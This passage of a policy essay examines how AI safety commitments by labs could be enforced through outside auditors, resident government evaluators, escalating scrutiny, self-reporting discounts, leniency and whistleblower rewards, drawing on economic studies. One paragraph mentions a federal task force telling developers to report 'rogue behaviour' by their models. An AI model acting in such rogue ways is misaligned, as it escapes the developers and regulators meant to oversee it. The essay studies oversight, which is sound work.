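Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, which adds a hiring deadline to the White House accord of September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the commitment is voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the auditor is to assess whether a company's safety controls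 work and report to an independent committee of the company's board.

The company therefore hires the auditor, and its own board receives the report. The accord is only two pages long, so each company and its auditor will presumably decide what the auditor may see. The arrangement resembles Gujarat's before the reform, except that a few well-known auditors may have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can improve audits in a concentrated market, but say recent American financial history suggests it isn't enough without a regulator.

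The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that ignores a bad audit breaks only a promise. State law could still make that promise partly enforceable. A company that copies the promise into its safety framework under California's SB 53 could be fined for breaking it. A company that misdescribes its audit in public could face the kind of deception claim that California has brought against OpenAI.

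Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk of catastrophe within 72 hours of an assessment. *Politico* obtained the confidential draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the newspaper's account. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". The government would thus receive the worst findings, but evaluators would still have a reason to please developers who may hire them again.

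The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of Congress, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. A company could not replace a government evaluator with a more lenient one, and an evaluator who works there every day would learn things that a yearly visitor would miss. The power to block a model would also add the severe penalty that SB 53 lacks.

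The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at plants since the late 1970s. It moves them to a new site after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. AI evaluators would face a stronger temptation to be lenient, because a developer could offer them a job at several times a government salary. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, and the leading developers are likely to release many more models in that time.

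### More scrutiny after a violation

Regulators can get some compliance even when they hardly ever impose a fine. In the 1980s, the economist Winston Harrington noted that American pollution regulators inspected rarely and seldom fined the violators they found, yet most plants seemed to comply most of the time. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), he showed that this can happen if a regulator inspects companies with a bad record more often and returns them to less frequent inspection once they comply.

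Suppose that complying costs a company $3 million per release and the maximum fine is $1 million. The company would rather pay the fine than comply, even if the regulator audited every release. Now suppose the regulator keeps two lists. On the ordinary list, it audits one release in ten, and if it finds a violation, it only moves the company to the strict list. On the strict list, it audits every release and fines every violation, but a company returns to the ordinary list after four clean releases in a row.

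Four clean releases cost the company $12 million. It can then expect to break the rules for ten releases before an audit catches it. The average cost over those 14 releases is about $860,000 per release, less than the $1 million per release it would pay by violating on the strict list. The company therefore complies whenever it is on the strict list and never pays a fine.

This method can achieve only limited compliance, because the company can always choose to pay $1 million every time and so will never spend more than that per release on compliance, on average. In the example it complies in 4 releases out of 14, and no choice of lists could raise that share above one in three. If complying cost $9.6 million, the earlier estimate of what a week's head start is worth to a developer of OpenAI's size, the maximum share would be about one in ten. The company also violates freely while it is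 on the ordinary list, much as Norwegian importers seem to have done when they expected a warning first.

The limit rises if being on the strict list is unpleasant in itself, and there is evidence that it can be. The EPA labels some repeat offenders "high priority violators", inspects them more and fines them more heavily. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer used plants' decisions about when to invest in cleaner equipment to estimate how much each consequence mattered to the plants. Most plants treated the label as a burden in addition to the fines. The economists calculated that pollution damage would rise by 164% if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but collected the same total in fines.

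That figure comes from a simulation and depends on the model being right about how plants plan ahead. It still suggests that regulators with small fines should concentrate them on repeat offenders. New York and Illinois do this to some extent by setting a higher maximum fine for later violations. They could also increase scrutiny. A developer that skipped a test might have to accept a level 2 audit instead of level 1, or let an outsider watch its next three biological tests. Waiting for that outsider before each release could well cost the developer more than the fine.

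### A discount for owning up

A regulator can also let companies report their own violations for a smaller penalty. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that this need not weaken deterrence. In the first example of the Monday release, the company had an 8% chance of a $20 million penalty, or $1.6 million on average. If it can confess and pay $1.5 million instead, it will. Breaking the rule then leads to an expected loss of $1.5 million instead of $1.6 million, so deterrence is almost as strong as before. The regulator learns of the violation without an investigation and can spend its time on companies that stay silent.

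The discount for self-reporting has to match the real chance of being caught. If confessing carried no penalty, the company could release the model, confess afterwards and keep the profit. If nobody would ever have found out, the company has no reason to confess and accept even a small penalty. When logs raise the chance of a penalty to 28.8%, as in the earlier example, the company will pay up to $5.76 million to settle. Better detection therefore makes self-reporting more valuable to the regulator.

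Publicity can discourage a company from confessing. In the earlier example, where exposure alone cost the company $5 million in business, staying silent costs it $3.7 million on average. A public confession costs at least $5 million, so the company stays silent even if the regulator waives the fine. The regulator could keep confessions confidential, but would then lose the deterrent effect of publicity. If detection were certain, silence would cost $7.4 million, and the company would confess publicly as long as the remaining fine was below $2.4 million.

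The discount also addresses the concern that logs discourage companies from looking for problems. In the earlier example based on Jennifer Arlen's argument, checking its own staff raised a company's expected penalties from $1 million to $1.8 million a year. If the company reports the 30% of violations that then come to light, and pays half the fine for them, its expected penalties fall to $900,000, which is less than it would pay without checking. Violations still don't become cheaper, because the average penalty for each one is $150,000 with the checks and $100,000 without them. If the checks cost $200,000 a year, the reduced fine has to be below about 44% of the full one for checking to save the company money.

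Since the 1990s, the EPA has offered to waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. The agency may still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that plants were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken action against them, which suggests that the offer alone doesn't persuade every company.

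A similar rule for AI could reduce or waive the penalty when a developer runs a test that no rule requires, finds a danger, reports it promptly and deals with it before releasing the model. SB 53 has no such provision. In October 2026, the federal task force behind the White House accord told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Developers will find that warning more persuasive once they know the penalty for staying silent and how much reporting would reduce it.

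### The first member of a cartel to confess

Leniency for companies that confess appears to deter price-fixing cartels. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has promised immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses before an investigation begins. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller examined 20 years of the department's cartel cases. Discoveries rose soon after the change and later fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones. Miller estimated that the policy raised the rate of detection by 62% and lowered the rate at which cartels form by 59%. Both figures depend on his model because nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden.

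Leniency probably works so well on cartels because each member fears that another will confess first. A skipped test is usually a secret within one company, so the company has no such fear. A regulator could create that fear by offering leniency to others who may know, such as the executive who signed the false approval or the cloud provider that rented out chips for an undeclared training run.

### Employees who know what the log leaves out

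Employees may know about a test that is missing from the log. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in industries without that opportunity.

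Health care may differ in other ways, and the study measured how frauds were discovered, not how many frauds were prevented by fear of whistleblowers. But the gap is large, and employees have good reason to want compensation. In 82% of the cases with a named whistleblower, that person reported losing their job, resigning under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not reward them, and it covers only staff who manage the risk of critical incidents. It protects them when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to a newspaper. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics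 had sought.

Suppose a sales manager learns that the company is about to release its model with the biological test unfinished. SB 53's special protection doesn't cover the manager. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, but the release may be lawful, depending on the company's framework. The manager could then be fired for reporting a serious danger. Extending SB 53's protection to all staff and contractors would close this gap, but it would also lead to more mistaken reports from people who don't understand the tests.

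A log would make both accurate and mistaken reports easier to check. An employee could give the Attorney General the date of an entry instead of copying confidential files, and an investigator could demand that entry and see whether the company had altered it.

Rewards for whistleblowers would be harder to arrange under the current fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Even 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $300,000, probably less than a year's pay for many of the researchers who would know that a test was missing. A state would have to raise the fine or use money from another source to offer a reward large enough to attract them.
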